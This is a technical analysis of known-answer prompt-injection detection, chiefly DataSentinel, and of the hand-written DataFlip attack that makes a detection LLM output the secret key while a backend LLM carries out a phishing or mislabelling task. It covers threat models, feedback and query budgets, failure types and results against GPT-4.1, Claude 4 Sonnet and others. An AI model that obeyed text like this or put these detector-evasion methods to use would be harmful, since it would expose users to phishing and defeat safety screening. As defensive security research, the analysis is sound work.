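This can fairly be considered outside the job of a detector that looks for injected instructions. But it matters to anyone who uses an LLM to filter spam, moderate posts or screen job applications, because an attacker on such a system usually wants this result, a different answer to the same question. For these users, the false negative rate of 0.87 may be the most relevant number in the evaluation. It does not by itself give the rate of successful attacks, because the backend LLM may still have produced the right label for data that passed the detector.

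The problem also extends beyond classification and doesn't require gradients. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduced *PIArena*, a platform for testing attacks and defences, in a paper that shares an author with *DataSentinel*. They found that when the injected task aligns with the target task, prompt injection can reduce to disinformation, and many existing defences become ineffective. They consider it fundamentally difficult to design a defence that works in this case.

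Suppose the stranger wants the user's email summary to include a false claim, such as that an invoice is overdue and payable to a new account. They can state the claim in an email without giving the assistant any command. The detection LLM repeats the key, and the backend LLM summarises the email correctly, including the false claim. Neither model makes a mistake, unlike in the case of the mislabelled review. To flag the email, a detector would need to know that the invoice was fake, and asking an LLM to repeat a key doesn't reveal that.

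## What the attacker wants, knows, sees and can change

An attacker who wants the assistant to write a reply with a malicious link has to evade known-answer detection, but one who only wants a false invoice in the user's summary doesn't, because their email contains no instruction to detect. How hard evasion is depends on what we assume about the attacker. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model.

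NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a slide presentation on the taxonomy, Vassilev lists query access as a capability, separate from knowledge. The separation is useful because an attacker may know how a detector works but be unable to send it emails, or the reverse.

Two published threat models matter most for known-answer detection. DataSentinel's developers used one to test their own detector, and Choudhary and colleagues used the other for DataFlip, their hand-written attack.

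| | DataSentinel's own tests | DataFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass the detector and hijack the backend LLM | The same |
| Access to the models | White-box, including gradients | Queries only |
| Template of the detection instruction | Known | Known |
| Secret key | Unknown | Unknown, and random at each check |
| Target data | Attacker can change it freely, but the hand-written attacks keep the benign text | Attacker can change it freely, and the attack replaces all of it |
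| Target and detection instructions | Outside the attacker's control | Outside the attacker's control |

The main difference is how much access the attacker has. DataSentinel's developers claim that a defence works, which is more convincing if the attacker is powerful. Choudhary and colleagues claim that an attack works, so their case is stronger when the attacker has as little access as possible. The two claims also bear on each other, because a white-box attacker can do anything a query-only attacker can, including using any text that gets past DataSentinel.

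### The same email in two prompts

The attacker has to find one contaminated text $x_c$ that meets two conditions at once:

$$f(s_t \| x_c) = y_e \quad\text{and}\quad k \in g(s_d(k) \| x_c).$$

The condition on $f$ is the hijacking of the backend LLM. The condition on $g$ means that the detection LLM's output contains the key, so the detector classifies the text as clean. (Choudhary and colleagues write this as $g(s_d(k) \| x_c) = k$, which is slightly more than the attacker needs, since the detector also accepts a key with other words around it.)

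The stranger's attack fails if the email meets only one condition. Suppose the email would easily make the backend LLM write the reply with the link, but it makes the detection LLM write that reply too. The key is missing from the detection LLM's output, so the application drops the email before it reaches the backend LLM. The stranger might then tone the email down until the detection LLM repeats the key. The email now reaches the backend LLM, which may just summarise it like any other message and tell the user that somebody wants them to sign something.

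The same text goes into the prompts of both the detection LLM and the backend LLM, so the attacker can't send a mild version to the first and a forceful one to the second. DataSentinel exploits this by making the detection LLM the easier of the two to hijack.

Some tests measure only half of the attacker's goal. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes a white-box attack on DataSentinel that adds 20 optimised tokens to an injected prompt. With spam detection as the injected task, the share of prompts that passed the detector rose from 0% to 100%. But the paper counts every prompt the detector classifies as benign as a success, whether or not it would hijack a backend LLM. The distinction matters because *DataSentinel* itself discusses inputs that pass its check but rarely hijack the backend LLM.

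Measuring the two halves separately doesn't solve the problem either. If a share $p$ of the attacker's emails would pass the detector and a share $h$ would hijack the backend LLM, the share that does both can be anywhere between

$$\max(0,\; p + h - 1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p,\; h).$$

If 50% of emails pass the detector and 50% hijack the model, the attacker may succeed anywhere from never to half the time, depending on how many emails do both. If both shares are 90%, the success rate must be between 80% and 90%. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by scoring each input on both conditions together. They set an input's score on the injected task to zero if the detector catches it, and call the average score the attack success value. Nasr and colleagues note that DataSentinel's evaluation was unusual among defences in requiring attacks to meet both conditions, and they followed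 its protocol when they attacked it.

The key changes from one check to the next and an LLM's output can vary, so the attacker aims for a high probability of meeting both conditions rather than a guarantee. Even a low probability may be enough. A phisher who sends one email to 10,000 users of the same assistant would get about 100 malicious replies from an attack that works 1% of the time.

The two-part goal seems to describe what a real attacker wants about right when the attacker's task differs from the user's own. The exception is a spammer who wants the wrong label from a spam filter. The goal is a little generous to the attacker because it covers only the backend LLM's output. The stranger in the email example still needs the assistant to send the reply, or the user to approve it, and then someone to click the link. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled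 Task Alignment* (2026), which is about agents, instead defines the attacker's goal by the whole sequence of the agent's actions.

The same paper also counts it as a failure if the agent detects the injection but doesn't finish the user's task.

### What comes back after a failed attempt

An attacker whose first email fails will want to know why. The table below orders the possible cases by how much the attacker learns about the detection LLM from each text they try.

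| Level of access | What the attacker sees | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | How small changes to the text would change the probability of the key | Suggests which words to replace |
| Output probabilities | The probability of the key, given this text | Shows whether the last edit helped, even if the text still fails |
| Text responses | The words that the model wrote | Shows what the model did instead of repeating the key |
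| Verdict | Pass or block | Shows only whether this text passed |
| No feedback | Nothing | The attacker works from what they already know |

Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access, black-box access with output scores, and black-box access to the final output alone. The last setting includes both generated text and bare labels. It makes sense to separate these for known-answer detection, because the detection LLM writes text that the detector reduces to a verdict, and an attacker might see either.

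An attacker who sees the detection LLM's output probabilities can recognize progress that doesn't change the verdict. Suppose an edit raises the chance that the LLM outputs the key from 0.1% to 5%. The detector will almost certainly block both versions, so an attacker who sees only verdicts learns nothing, while one who sees the probabilities knows to keep the edit and try another. *JevBreak* (2026) studies this problem in systems where an LLM picks from a fixed list of answers, for example whether a message is an attack. The operator of such a system needs the probabilities to set a threshold, but an attacker can use them to check whether the last change helped. Known-answer detection has an advantage here because it has no threshold and its operator has no reason to give out probabilities.

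An attacker who sees the detection LLM's output may also see the key, but this does little harm if the detector draws a new key for the next check. The output is probably more useful to the attacker when the key is missing, because it then shows which part of the email the model followed.

An error message can reveal the detector's verdict to the attacker. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who refines each query using the application's earlier responses and denial messages. But that attacker is a user trying to extract the application's hidden instructions, and gets a reply to every attempt. A stranger who emails somebody else's inbox finds out that the attack worked only if the reply with the link arrives. If nothing arrives, the detector may have flagged the email, the backend LLM may have ignored it, or the user may not have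 asked for a summary that day. The stranger therefore gets at most one bit of feedback on the two conditions combined, and can't tell which one failed.

The weakest attacker gets no feedback. *PIDS-Bench* tests detectors this way, with attacks drawn from a fixed distribution. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* also has a static attacker, who writes the text before the agent starts and never queries the agent. An attack written without feedback can still be adaptive if its author has read how the detector works.

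The attacker's access to the target model can also differ from their access to the detector. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), the attacker adjusts the text according to how the target model behaves but never sees the detector's scores. This is plausible for an attack on a commercial assistant, because the attacker can open their own account and practise on the target model but cannot access the detector that screens the victim's mail.

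Choudhary and colleagues give DataFlip's attacker query access to both the backend LLM and the detection LLM, but no access to their weights or gradients. They set no limit on the number of queries. They also don't specify whether a query to the detection LLM returns text, probabilities or only a verdict, or whether the queries go to the deployed application or to a private copy. DataFlip therefore falls somewhere between the second and fourth rows of the table.

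The gap matters less for DataFlip than it would for an automated search, because DataFlip is a fixed, hand-written template and involves no optimisation. Queries help the person who writes and tests the template, but anyone who copies it can send it without any feedback. So query-only access is arguably more than an attacker needs to use DataFlip, as opposed to inventing it.

DataSentinel's public weights make the threat model harder to apply. An attacker who downloads the detection LLM can compute gradients and query their own copy as often as they like without anyone noticing. "Query-only" therefore describes the access DataFlip uses, which is less than an attacker on DataSentinel could have.

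An attacker who practises on a private copy of the detector can fail without the risk of getting caught. *AutoPI* (2026), a system for testing agents automatically, gives its attacker many attempts, which the paper calls deliberately permissive because each failure is a chance to get caught. Nasr and colleagues say that GCG, a common gradient-based attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. A stranger who sent that many emails to one inbox would certainly attract attention. On a private copy, at the 1.6 seconds per check that DataSentinel's developers measured, the same number of queries would take just under five days one at a time, and less if the attacker ran several at once. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that falls to a few days of GPU time shouldn't be considered secure in the way that a cipher is.

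An operator could fine-tune their own detection LLM and keep the weights private. The attacker would then have to practise on the public model and hope that the attack transfers. But if the operator sells the detector for use in many applications, the attacker can presumably become a customer, run it on their own application, and see which emails get through.

It is realistic to assume that attackers have white-box access to DataSentinel if it is deployed as released, but too pessimistic to assume this for a private detector. Query access to a private detector is realistic if outsiders can buy the service, but doubtful if they can't. A skilled person may need only a little feedback. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and report that people succeeded in all the cases evaluated, even with limited information and feedback from the target system.

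### A public template and a secret key

Both threat models assume that the attacker knows the template of the detection instruction, meaning its fixed wording with a blank for the key, but not the key that the detector will put there. *PromptLocate* (2025), a method for finding the injected part of contaminated data, uses a detector based on DataSentinel and makes the same assumption in its adaptive tests. Its attacker also knows the set of possible keys, all strings of seven characters, but this helps little without the key itself.

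It's reasonable to assume the attacker knows the template, since Choudhary and colleagues took theirs from earlier published work. An operator can change the wording, but the new version could leak through an employee, a supplier or a log.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) proposes a model that removes injected instructions from data. The paper tests this model against an attacker who knows the whole system and its defences, and calls this an unrealistic but useful worst case. A criminal who sends the same phishing email to a million people probably doesn't know which detector each of them has, but could write the email to evade the most popular one.

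Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON gives some evidence of how much this knowledge helps an attacker. MELON is a defence for agents that also depends on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any of its actions. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, an automated search with no explicit knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the rate rose to 95%. MELON works differently from known-answer detection, so the numbers may not carry over, but they suggest that an operator shouldn't rely much on hiding the template.

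In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works but doesn't have the key. A design is harder to keep secret than a short key, and harder to replace. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for the standard assumption that an attacker knows the design of the system. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* follows the same principle, giving its attacker every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials.

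Known-answer detection appears to follow Kerckhoffs's principle. The template can be public because the key is random and the detector discards each key after one check.

The analogy to encryption breaks down because an LLM handles the key. Encryption software applies the same fixed operations to any message, so an attacker can't write a message that makes it do something else. The detection LLM has the key in its prompt next to the attacker's email, and it may follow instructions in that email. DataSentinel trains its detection LLM to do so. This puts an attacker who doesn't know the key in a much better position than one facing encryption software.

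The attacker also doesn't need to learn the key to pass known-answer detection. The detection LLM only has to output the key, and the attacker may never see that output. By contrast, someone who wants to read an encrypted message has to recover either the key or the text. Having 8 billion possible keys makes guessing hopeless, but it doesn't prevent the attacker from getting the detection LLM to output the right one in other ways.

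Besides satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle, a modern cipher has to withstand chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker gets the key holder to decrypt messages that the attacker picked. Choudhary and colleagues compare known-answer detection to early definitions of encryption that couldn't account for such attacks. The comparison is good because an attacker who sends an email to the detector also chooses what the key holder will process.

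In their threat model for DataFlip, Choudhary and colleagues assume that the detector draws a random key for each check, but their main tests use the key specified in *DataSentinel*. This difference probably matters little, because DataFlip's text doesn't contain the key, and a separate test used 500 detection instructions with random keys.

The threat model also doesn't specify whether the attacker knows the target instruction. *AutoPI* gives its attacker the user's current task, which a real attacker rarely knows. The stranger in the email example can guess that an email assistant will summarise emails, but perhaps not that the user will ask it today for "anything from the bank".

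### One email among fifty

The attacker can otherwise change only the target data. The owner of a web page can replace all of its content. Someone who comments on another person's page can add to the benign text but not remove it. A stranger who sends one email to an inbox controls only that email, not the contents of the others or the order in which they appear.

Choudhary and colleagues write the first two cases as follows, where $z$ is a trigger, meaning wording that makes a model more likely to follow the injected instruction:

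$$x_c = z \| s_e \| x_e \quad\text{(replacing everything)}$$

$$x_c = x_t \| z \| s_e \| x_e \quad\text{(adding to benign text).}$$

In DataFlip's threat model, the attacker replaces all of the data, including the benign text. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the benign text makes the attack more effective and generally less stealthy. It is more effective because the backend LLM then has no emails to summarise and little to do except follow the injected instruction.

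The running example, however, is a set of 50 emails, one of which is malicious. The attacker can't delete the other 49, so the main tests didn't cover this situation. DataFlip would probably still work at least some of the time with other emails around it, but this would need testing.

Benign text could help one half of the stranger's goal and hurt the other. With 49 ordinary emails in the prompt, the detection LLM may be more likely to overlook the stranger's instruction and repeat the key, which would help the attack evade detection. But the backend LLM may also overlook the instruction, and then it wouldn't carry it out. If the attack depends on the detection LLM following the stranger's text, the extra emails could hurt both halves.

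Much also depends on how the application uses the detector. An assistant might check each email separately and then summarise them all together. In that case, the two models no longer receive the same data, and the stranger needs

$$k \in g(s_d(k) \| x_c) \quad\text{and}\quad f(s_t \| x_1 \| \dots \| x_c \| \dots \| x_n) = y_e,$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the other emails. The detection LLM sees only the stranger's text, just as in DataFlip's tests, so the detection rates from those tests may apply fairly well. The backend LLM sees the text among many other emails, so the tests may overestimate how often the stranger hijacks it.

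Other attacks on DataSentinel kept the benign text and changed less of the data than DataFlip does. DataSentinel's developers kept it in their hand-written attacks, even though their threat model allowed the attacker to change the data freely. Nasr and colleagues put the attacker's text in front of the data and left the data in place, because the attacker wanted the backend LLM to do a different task on that data, such as classifying a film review as spam.

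The amount of benign text matters for other defences too. *PromptLocate* tries to find and remove the injected part of contaminated data, and notes that this is meaningless if the attacker controls all of the data, since the whole text is then the injected prompt. Detection can still be useful in that case, because the application can discard the whole text without losing anything worth keeping.

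Stealth matters mainly when a person might look at the data. An email made up entirely of commands to an AI assistant would seem odd to anyone who opened it, so an attacker can hide the commands behind an ordinary lure, as in the phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed. If only an agent visits a web page, no person will notice the commands, but the attacker may still have to keep some ordinary content there, if only to give the agent a reason to visit.

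The assumption that the attacker can replace all the target data is therefore realistic for an assistant that summarises one web page, one attachment or one job application at a time, but not for one that summarises an inbox, unless the user has only one unread email. For an application that combines many sources, DataFlip's success against the backend LLM is probably an upper bound for that wording of the attack.

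Neither threat model lets the attacker alter the target instruction or the detection instruction. This is realistic, since both come from the user or the operator, and someone who could rewrite them would have little need for prompt injection. The attacker's text therefore always appears in a prompt with an instruction the attacker didn't write. When the detector runs, that instruction contains the secret key.

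## Why the secret key fails to separate clean from contaminated data

Known-answer detection classifies data as clean when the detection LLM outputs the key, on the assumption that the model followed the detection instruction and met no competing one. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this inference is invalid because the model can also output the key by following the attacker's text. They call this a structural vulnerability, meaning that it comes from the check's design and fine-tuning can't easily remove it.

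### Two axioms for contaminated data

A prompt with contaminated data contains at least two instructions, so "the model followed its instructions" is ambiguous. Choudhary and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with an imaginary perfect follower of instructions, called an oracle and written $\mathcal{E}$. Given an instruction $s$ and a whole prompt $p$, the oracle's output $\mathcal{E}(s, p)$ is the result of carrying out $s$ correctly, using whatever parts of $p$ the instruction calls for. A real model counts as following $s$ if its output matches $\mathcal{E}(s, p)$.

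They then state two axioms about how the detection LLM $g$ should behave when the data is contaminated, so that its whole prompt is $p_c = s_d(k) \| x_c$. The first is that it should ignore the detection instruction, and so not output the key:

$$g(p_c) \neq \mathcal{E}(s_d(k),\, p_c) = k.$$

The second is that it should follow the injected instruction instead:

$$g(p_c) = \mathcal{E}(s_e,\, p_c) = y_e.$$

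These "axioms" are closer to a specification than to self-evident truths, and real models often violate them. In the email example, the first axiom requires an output without DGDSGNH, and the second requires the reply with the malicious link. DataSentinel's fine-tuned model met both when it answered "negative" to an injected sentiment task.

A model can satisfy both axioms only if the two instructions lead to different outputs:

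$$\mathcal{E}(s_d(k),\, p_c) \neq \mathcal{E}(s_e,\, p_c).$$

If the outputs are the same, a model that follows the second axiom outputs the key, which violates the first. The detector then classifies the data as clean even though the model followed the injected instruction, as its designers intended.

With ordinary attacks, the outputs always differ in practice because a phishing reply or a sentiment label has no connection to a random string of seven letters. But the attacker writes the injected instruction, so nothing in the detector enforces this condition. It holds as long as attackers ask for outputs unrelated to the key.

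### How text can call for a key its author doesn't know

An attacker doesn't need to know the key to make the two outputs match, even though it doesn't exist yet when they write the email. Choudhary and colleagues divide the detector's assumption about the key into two parts. They accept that nobody can feasibly guess the key, but reject the claim that it will appear in the output only if the detection LLM follows the detection instruction.

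The second part fails because an instruction can refer to something its author has never seen. For example, a form can tell a clerk to copy the reference number from the top of the page into a box at the bottom, even though the form's designer didn't know what the number would be. Similarly, the detection LLM's prompt contains the key, the defender's request and the stranger's email, so text in the email can have the key as its correct output without containing any part of it.

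Choudhary and colleagues compare the detector's assumption to a program made of pure functions. A pure function computes its result only from the inputs passed to it. If an injected instruction worked like that, it would produce the same phishing reply in any prompt, and the key would be safe from it. In an LLM, however, the detection instruction and the injected instruction share one context window (the text that the model processes together), and the model can use any part of it when it carries out either instruction. The oracle in the axioms therefore takes both the instruction and the whole prompt as inputs. The same injected instruction can have one correct output after the detection instruction and another after the user's request for a summary.

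A new random key for each check therefore protects only against an attacker who has extracted an earlier key. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* warns of such extraction, but in Choudhary and colleagues' argument the attacker never learns the key. The model copies whichever key is in the prompt, so the attack works as well against a new key as against an old one. It would also work against a key of seventy characters, provided that the model can still copy it accurately.

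### Type I and Type II failures

Contaminated data can therefore pass in two ways. In a Type I failure, the detection LLM follows the detection instruction despite the contamination. In a Type II failure, it follows the injected instruction, and its output contains the key.

| The detection LLM follows | Ordinary injected instruction | Injected instruction that yields the key |
|---|---|---|
| The detection instruction | Passes (Type I) | Passes (Type I) |
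| The injected instruction | Flagged | Passes (Type II) |
| Neither | Flagged | Flagged |

GPT-4's missed detections on grammar correction in the 2023 benchmark look like Type I failures. The attacks did not try to produce the key, so GPT-4 must have repeated it in response to the defender's instruction. A Type I failure is an ordinary classification error, the kind any detector makes when the signs of an attack are too faint. Developers can reduce these errors by making the detection LLM more likely to follow injected instructions, as DataSentinel does.

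In a Type II failure, the model identifies the injected instruction, prioritizes it and carries it out, so the failure isn't a lapse in this sense. A stronger tendency to follow such instructions only makes the failure more likely.

Choudhary and colleagues consider Type II failures unlikely unless the attacker designs for them. This is probably right for most attacks, but a request to reveal a hidden prompt, like those in LeakBench, could cause a Type II failure by accident.

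Choudhary and colleagues define both failures by comparing outputs. A Type I failure occurs when the model's output equals the oracle's output for the detection instruction, and a Type II failure occurs when it equals the oracle's output for an injected instruction that yields the key. But when the injected instruction yields the key, both oracle outputs are $k$, so any output that meets one definition also meets the other.

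The obvious fix is to define the types according to which instruction caused the output, as Choudhary and colleagues clearly intend. The key alone doesn't show the cause, so they tested for it with an injected instruction that called for an extra word after the key. A model that was only repeating the key for the defender would not be expected to add that word, but DataSentinel's model added it in about 95% of trials. So Type II failures do happen, and the distinction is not just notational.

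### Adding up the false negatives

Let $\epsilon_1$ be the probability that the detection LLM follows the detection instruction when the data is contaminated, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that it follows the injected instruction. Let $I$ be 1 if carrying out the injected instruction yields the key, and 0 if it doesn't. Every Type I case is a false negative. A case where the model follows the injected instruction is a false negative only if $I = 1$. If the model can't do both at once, the probabilities add:

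$$\mathrm{FNR} = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 \cdot I.$$

The false negative rate is $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ for an attack designed around the detector, but only $\epsilon_1$ for an ordinary attack, because the second term vanishes.

(A model sometimes does do both, for example by printing the key and then the phishing reply. The detector passes that output because it contains the key, so it makes sense to count it under $\epsilon_1$. And since the oracle never makes mistakes, a model that tries to follow the injected instruction but garbles the key counts as following neither.)

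Suppose a developer has an untuned model and a version fine-tuned to follow injected instructions more readily. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Untuned model | More obedient model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the detection instruction ($\epsilon_1$) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Follows the injected instruction ($\epsilon_2$) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Follows neither | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| False negative rate if $I = 0$ | 0.30 | 0.02 |
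| False negative rate if $I = 1$ | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Of 1,000 contaminated emails with ordinary injected instructions, the untuned model misses 300 and the fine-tuned model, which follows instructions more closely, misses 20. A developer who tested only on these emails would think fine-tuning had fixed the detector. Of 1,000 emails whose injected instructions yield the key, the untuned model misses 900 and the fine-tuned model misses 970. Fine-tuning reduced $\epsilon_1$ by moving cases from the first row to the second, and both rows are misses when $I = 1$.

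The last two rows of the table also show that the formula has a simpler form in the adaptive case. The model follows the detection instruction, the injected one or neither, so if $\epsilon_0$ is the probability of neither,

$$\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 = 1, \quad\text{and so}\quad \mathrm{FNR} = 1 - \epsilon_0 \ \text{ when } I = 1.$$

Choudhary and colleagues don't write their argument this way, but this formulation makes it stronger in one respect and weaker in another. It is stronger because the balance between $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ no longer matters. If the injected instruction also yields the key, a detection LLM that always follows one of the two instructions has a false negative rate of 100%, whichever one it follows.

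It is weaker because Choudhary and colleagues also say that fine-tuning makes the vulnerability worse. By this accounting, moving probability from $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_2$ does no harm by itself. The detector gets worse only by as much as fine-tuning reduces the probability that the model follows neither instruction, which is seven percentage points in the invented example. The drop could be much larger if the untuned model is poor and often follows neither.

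The example also simplifies by using the same $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ for both kinds of attack. These two values depend on how the attacker words the email, and a model might well follow a plain command more reliably than a more complicated one.

### A detection LLM that resists injection

If Type II failures occur because the detection LLM obeys the attacker, a developer might try one that doesn't. *DataSentinel* reports a test of this with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in outside data. Contaminated inputs passed 99% of the time when the detector was a StruQ model and 95% of the time when it was a SecAlign model.

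These detectors perform very poorly by the usual measure, as the formula predicts for a model with $\epsilon_1$ close to 1. The attacker doesn't need an instruction that yields the key, because the model repeats the key without one.

However, only 5% of the contaminated inputs that passed the StruQ detector hijacked the backend LLM, and only 4% of those that passed the SecAlign detector did. Given false negative rates of 99% and 95%, the share of all contaminated inputs that both passed the detector and hijacked the backend was about $0.99 \times 0.05$, or 5%, for StruQ and $0.95 \times 0.04$, or just under 4%, for SecAlign.

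The backend LLM, rather than the detectors, kept the attack success rate low. The StruQ detector blocked only 1% of the inputs, so even if all of those would have hijacked the backend LLM, the success rate without a detector would have been at most 6%. The SecAlign detector blocked 5%, which puts the limit at about 9%. In both cases the backend LLM resisted more than 90% of the inputs on its own. Either detector would have given almost no protection to a backend LLM that was easier to hijack.

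The test does reveal a limit of Choudhary and colleagues' formula, which covers only the detection LLM. An attack also has to hijack the backend LLM, and the two types of failure probably differ in how often that happens. Let $h_1$ be the share of Type I misses that hijack the backend LLM, and $h_2$ the share of Type II misses that do. The attacker then succeeds with probability

$$\epsilon_1 h_1 + \epsilon_2 \cdot I \cdot h_2.$$

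When a detection LLM ignores an injected instruction, this is some evidence that the instruction is weak, and a backend LLM that behaves similarly may ignore it too. If so, $h_1$ will be small and many Type I failures will be harmless. A Type II failure is evidence that the instruction is strong. The detection LLM put the attacker's text ahead of an explicit request from the defender, so the same text may also override the user's request. This is a better reason to worry about fine-tuning than the false negative rate, because replacing Type I failures with Type II failures may make each miss more dangerous while leaving the number of misses about the same.

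It is hard to say how much more dangerous. If an attacker always sends the same text, $h_1$ and $h_2$ should be about equal, because the backend LLM processes that text without any information about what the detection LLM did. The two can differ only across a range of texts, some more forceful than others. An attacker also can't get $h_2$ just by passing the detector. An injected instruction that simply yielded the key in every prompt would pass but then achieve nothing, since the backend LLM's prompt contains no key and the attacker doesn't want one there anyway. The attacker's text has to make the detection LLM output the key and the backend LLM output the phishing reply.

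Choudhary and colleagues argue that such text is always possible, because the detection instruction has a fixed answer whatever the data, while the answer to the user's instruction depends on the data. Text could in principle exploit this difference, but it doesn't follow that a particular pair of models will respond to it as the attacker wants.

### Which steps are logic and which depend on the model

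The core argument doesn't need an experiment. The detection rule checks only for the key, and an attacker can write an instruction whose correct output is the key without knowing the key. So the key's presence doesn't imply that the data is clean, whatever the model or key length. The formula for the false negative rate also follows from logic alone if the two types of failure are mutually exclusive.

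None of this gives a value for $\epsilon_2$. An oracle would carry out the attacker's instruction perfectly, but a small model might fail to follow it, and a detection LLM that couldn't follow complicated instructions would be safe from attacks that rely on them. Choudhary and colleagues expect such attacks to become easier as LLMs get better at following instructions. This seems right for the detection LLM but is less clear for the backend LLM, since developers also train newer models to disregard instructions in outside data, and an attack succeeds only if both models follow its instructions.

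The claim that DataSentinel's fine-tuning raised $\epsilon_2$ is also empirical, and the evidence is mixed. The fine-tuned model missed far more of Choudhary and colleagues' adaptive attacks than untuned Mistral-7B did. But the untuned model also flagged most clean texts, so its low false negative rate may reflect a high $\epsilon_0$ rather than a low $\epsilon_2$. A fair comparison would need an untuned model that reliably repeats the key on clean data.

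DataSentinel's training also did not directly reward the second axiom. Its objective trains the detection LLM to output the key on clean data and anything else on contaminated data, with no term for producing the attacker's desired output. Following the injected instruction is one way to avoid printing the key, and evidently the way the model learned. In principle, it could have learned to print a fixed warning whenever the data contained an instruction. Such a model would satisfy the first axiom but violate the second, and it would catch both types of attack.

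So the second axiom isn't strictly necessary for the detector to work, which bears on whether the flaw is "structural". Choudhary and colleagues describe a tension in which training pushes the model to follow injected instructions but also not to output the key when an injected instruction leads to it. These demands are hard to reconcile, but they aren't contradictory. A model can satisfy both by treating instructions that involve the key as an exception, or by reporting injected instructions instead of following them. The first approach requires the model to recognise a practically unlimited number of rewordings. The second, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss repairs, turns the detection LLM into an ordinary classifier and gives up the idea that made known-answer detection different.

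Calling the flaw "structural" seems justified in a narrower sense. Known-answer detection identifies an attack by the model's obedience to the attacker, which lets the attacker control the output that the detector checks. No choice of key changes that, and neither does making the model more or less obedient. Choudhary and colleagues also blame the detector for judging the model only by its output, and compare it to k-anonymity, a privacy rule for published data that failed against people with outside information. This second explanation is less convincing, because a classifier's verdict is also an output. The difference is that a classifier's designers don't want it to follow instructions in the text.

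Choudhary and colleagues go too far when they conclude that known-answer detection is inherently more prone to false negatives than a standard classifier. Their formula adds a term that a classifier doesn't have, but the total isn't necessarily larger, because a classifier's equivalent of $\epsilon_1$ may be much higher. It was higher for most of the classifiers in DataSentinel's comparison on existing attacks. Classifiers also have blind spots against adaptive attacks, and they didn't test a classifier. They can fairly claim that the blind spot in known-answer detection is easier to find. An attacker who reads how the detector works can deduce what kind of text will pass, but usually has to search for a trained classifier's mistakes because they aren't documented.

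Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, objected in 2022 to using one language model to protect another, because an attacker can write instructions for the detector as well as for the model it protects. By his reasoning, replacing known-answer detection with an LLM classifier would make the attack harder to write but would not fix the underlying problem.

How much the difference in difficulty matters depends on the standard of security. Nasr and colleagues point out that formal definitions in cryptography cover every attacker within some limit on computing power, not just the attacks already tried. By that standard, a single text that reliably passes the detector and hijacks the backend LLM breaks the defence, whether a person wrote it in an afternoon or a cluster of GPUs found it in a week. The logical part of Choudhary and colleagues' argument gives good reason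 to expect that such a text exists, but whether one exists for DataSentinel and a current backend LLM has to be tested by experiment.

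## The DataFlip experiments against DataSentinel

Choudhary and colleagues wrote such a text by hand. Their attack, DataFlip, makes the detection LLM output the secret key and the backend LLM do the injected task, although both models receive the same words. They ran three experiments with it on the fine-tuned model that DataSentinel's developers had released. They measured how often the attacker's text gets the model to output a random key, how often the full attack passes the detector and hijacks a backend LLM, and whether the fine-tuned model does better or worse than an untuned one.

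The DataFlip experiments used a single template for the full attack and changed only the injected task, but they used a modified text to measure key recovery. The paper doesn't report how many wordings were tried before the final template, so the experiments show how well the finished attack works, but not how many queries a person would need to write it.

### Recovering 500 random keys

For the key recovery test, Choudhary and colleagues generated 500 detection instructions, each with its own random seven-letter key. After each instruction, they placed a shortened version of the attack that omitted the injected task and requested only the key and an extra word. A trial counted as a success only if the output contained both, since the extra word indicates that the model followed the attacker's text.

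The model succeeded in 474 of 500 trials (94.8%), with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Using a different extra word made no significant difference, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the particular word.

Such text would pass the detector at least 94.8% of the time. This test counts an output with the key but without the extra word as a failure, even though the detector, which searches only for the key, would classify the data as clean. However, the cut-down text is easier to follow than the full attack, which also has to include a task for the backend LLM.

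### The main test

The main test used the same seven tasks as *DataSentinel*, with 100 examples of each. Choudhary and colleagues paired each injected task with the other six as target tasks, producing 600 contaminated inputs per injected task and 4,200 in total. The test therefore excluded cases where the attacker and the user want the same task done.

The backend LLMs were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version). The table gives the percentage of inputs the detector caught, then the attack success value for each backend LLM, also as a percentage.

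| Injected task | Detected | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate detection | 1.33 | 45.0 | 64.5 | 48.8 | 64.0 |
| Grammar correction | 2.50 | 42.2 | 50.3 | 24.0 | 14.3 |
| Spam detection | 5.00 | 59.3 | 84.3 | 50.3 | 70.7 |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.33 | 59.8 | 88.8 | 52.7 | 71.3 |
| Duplicate sentences | 11.83 | 51.5 | 58.2 | 38.3 | 51.2 |
| Natural language inference | 12.67 | 72.8 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 62.7 |
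| Summarisation | 53.50 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 10.4 |

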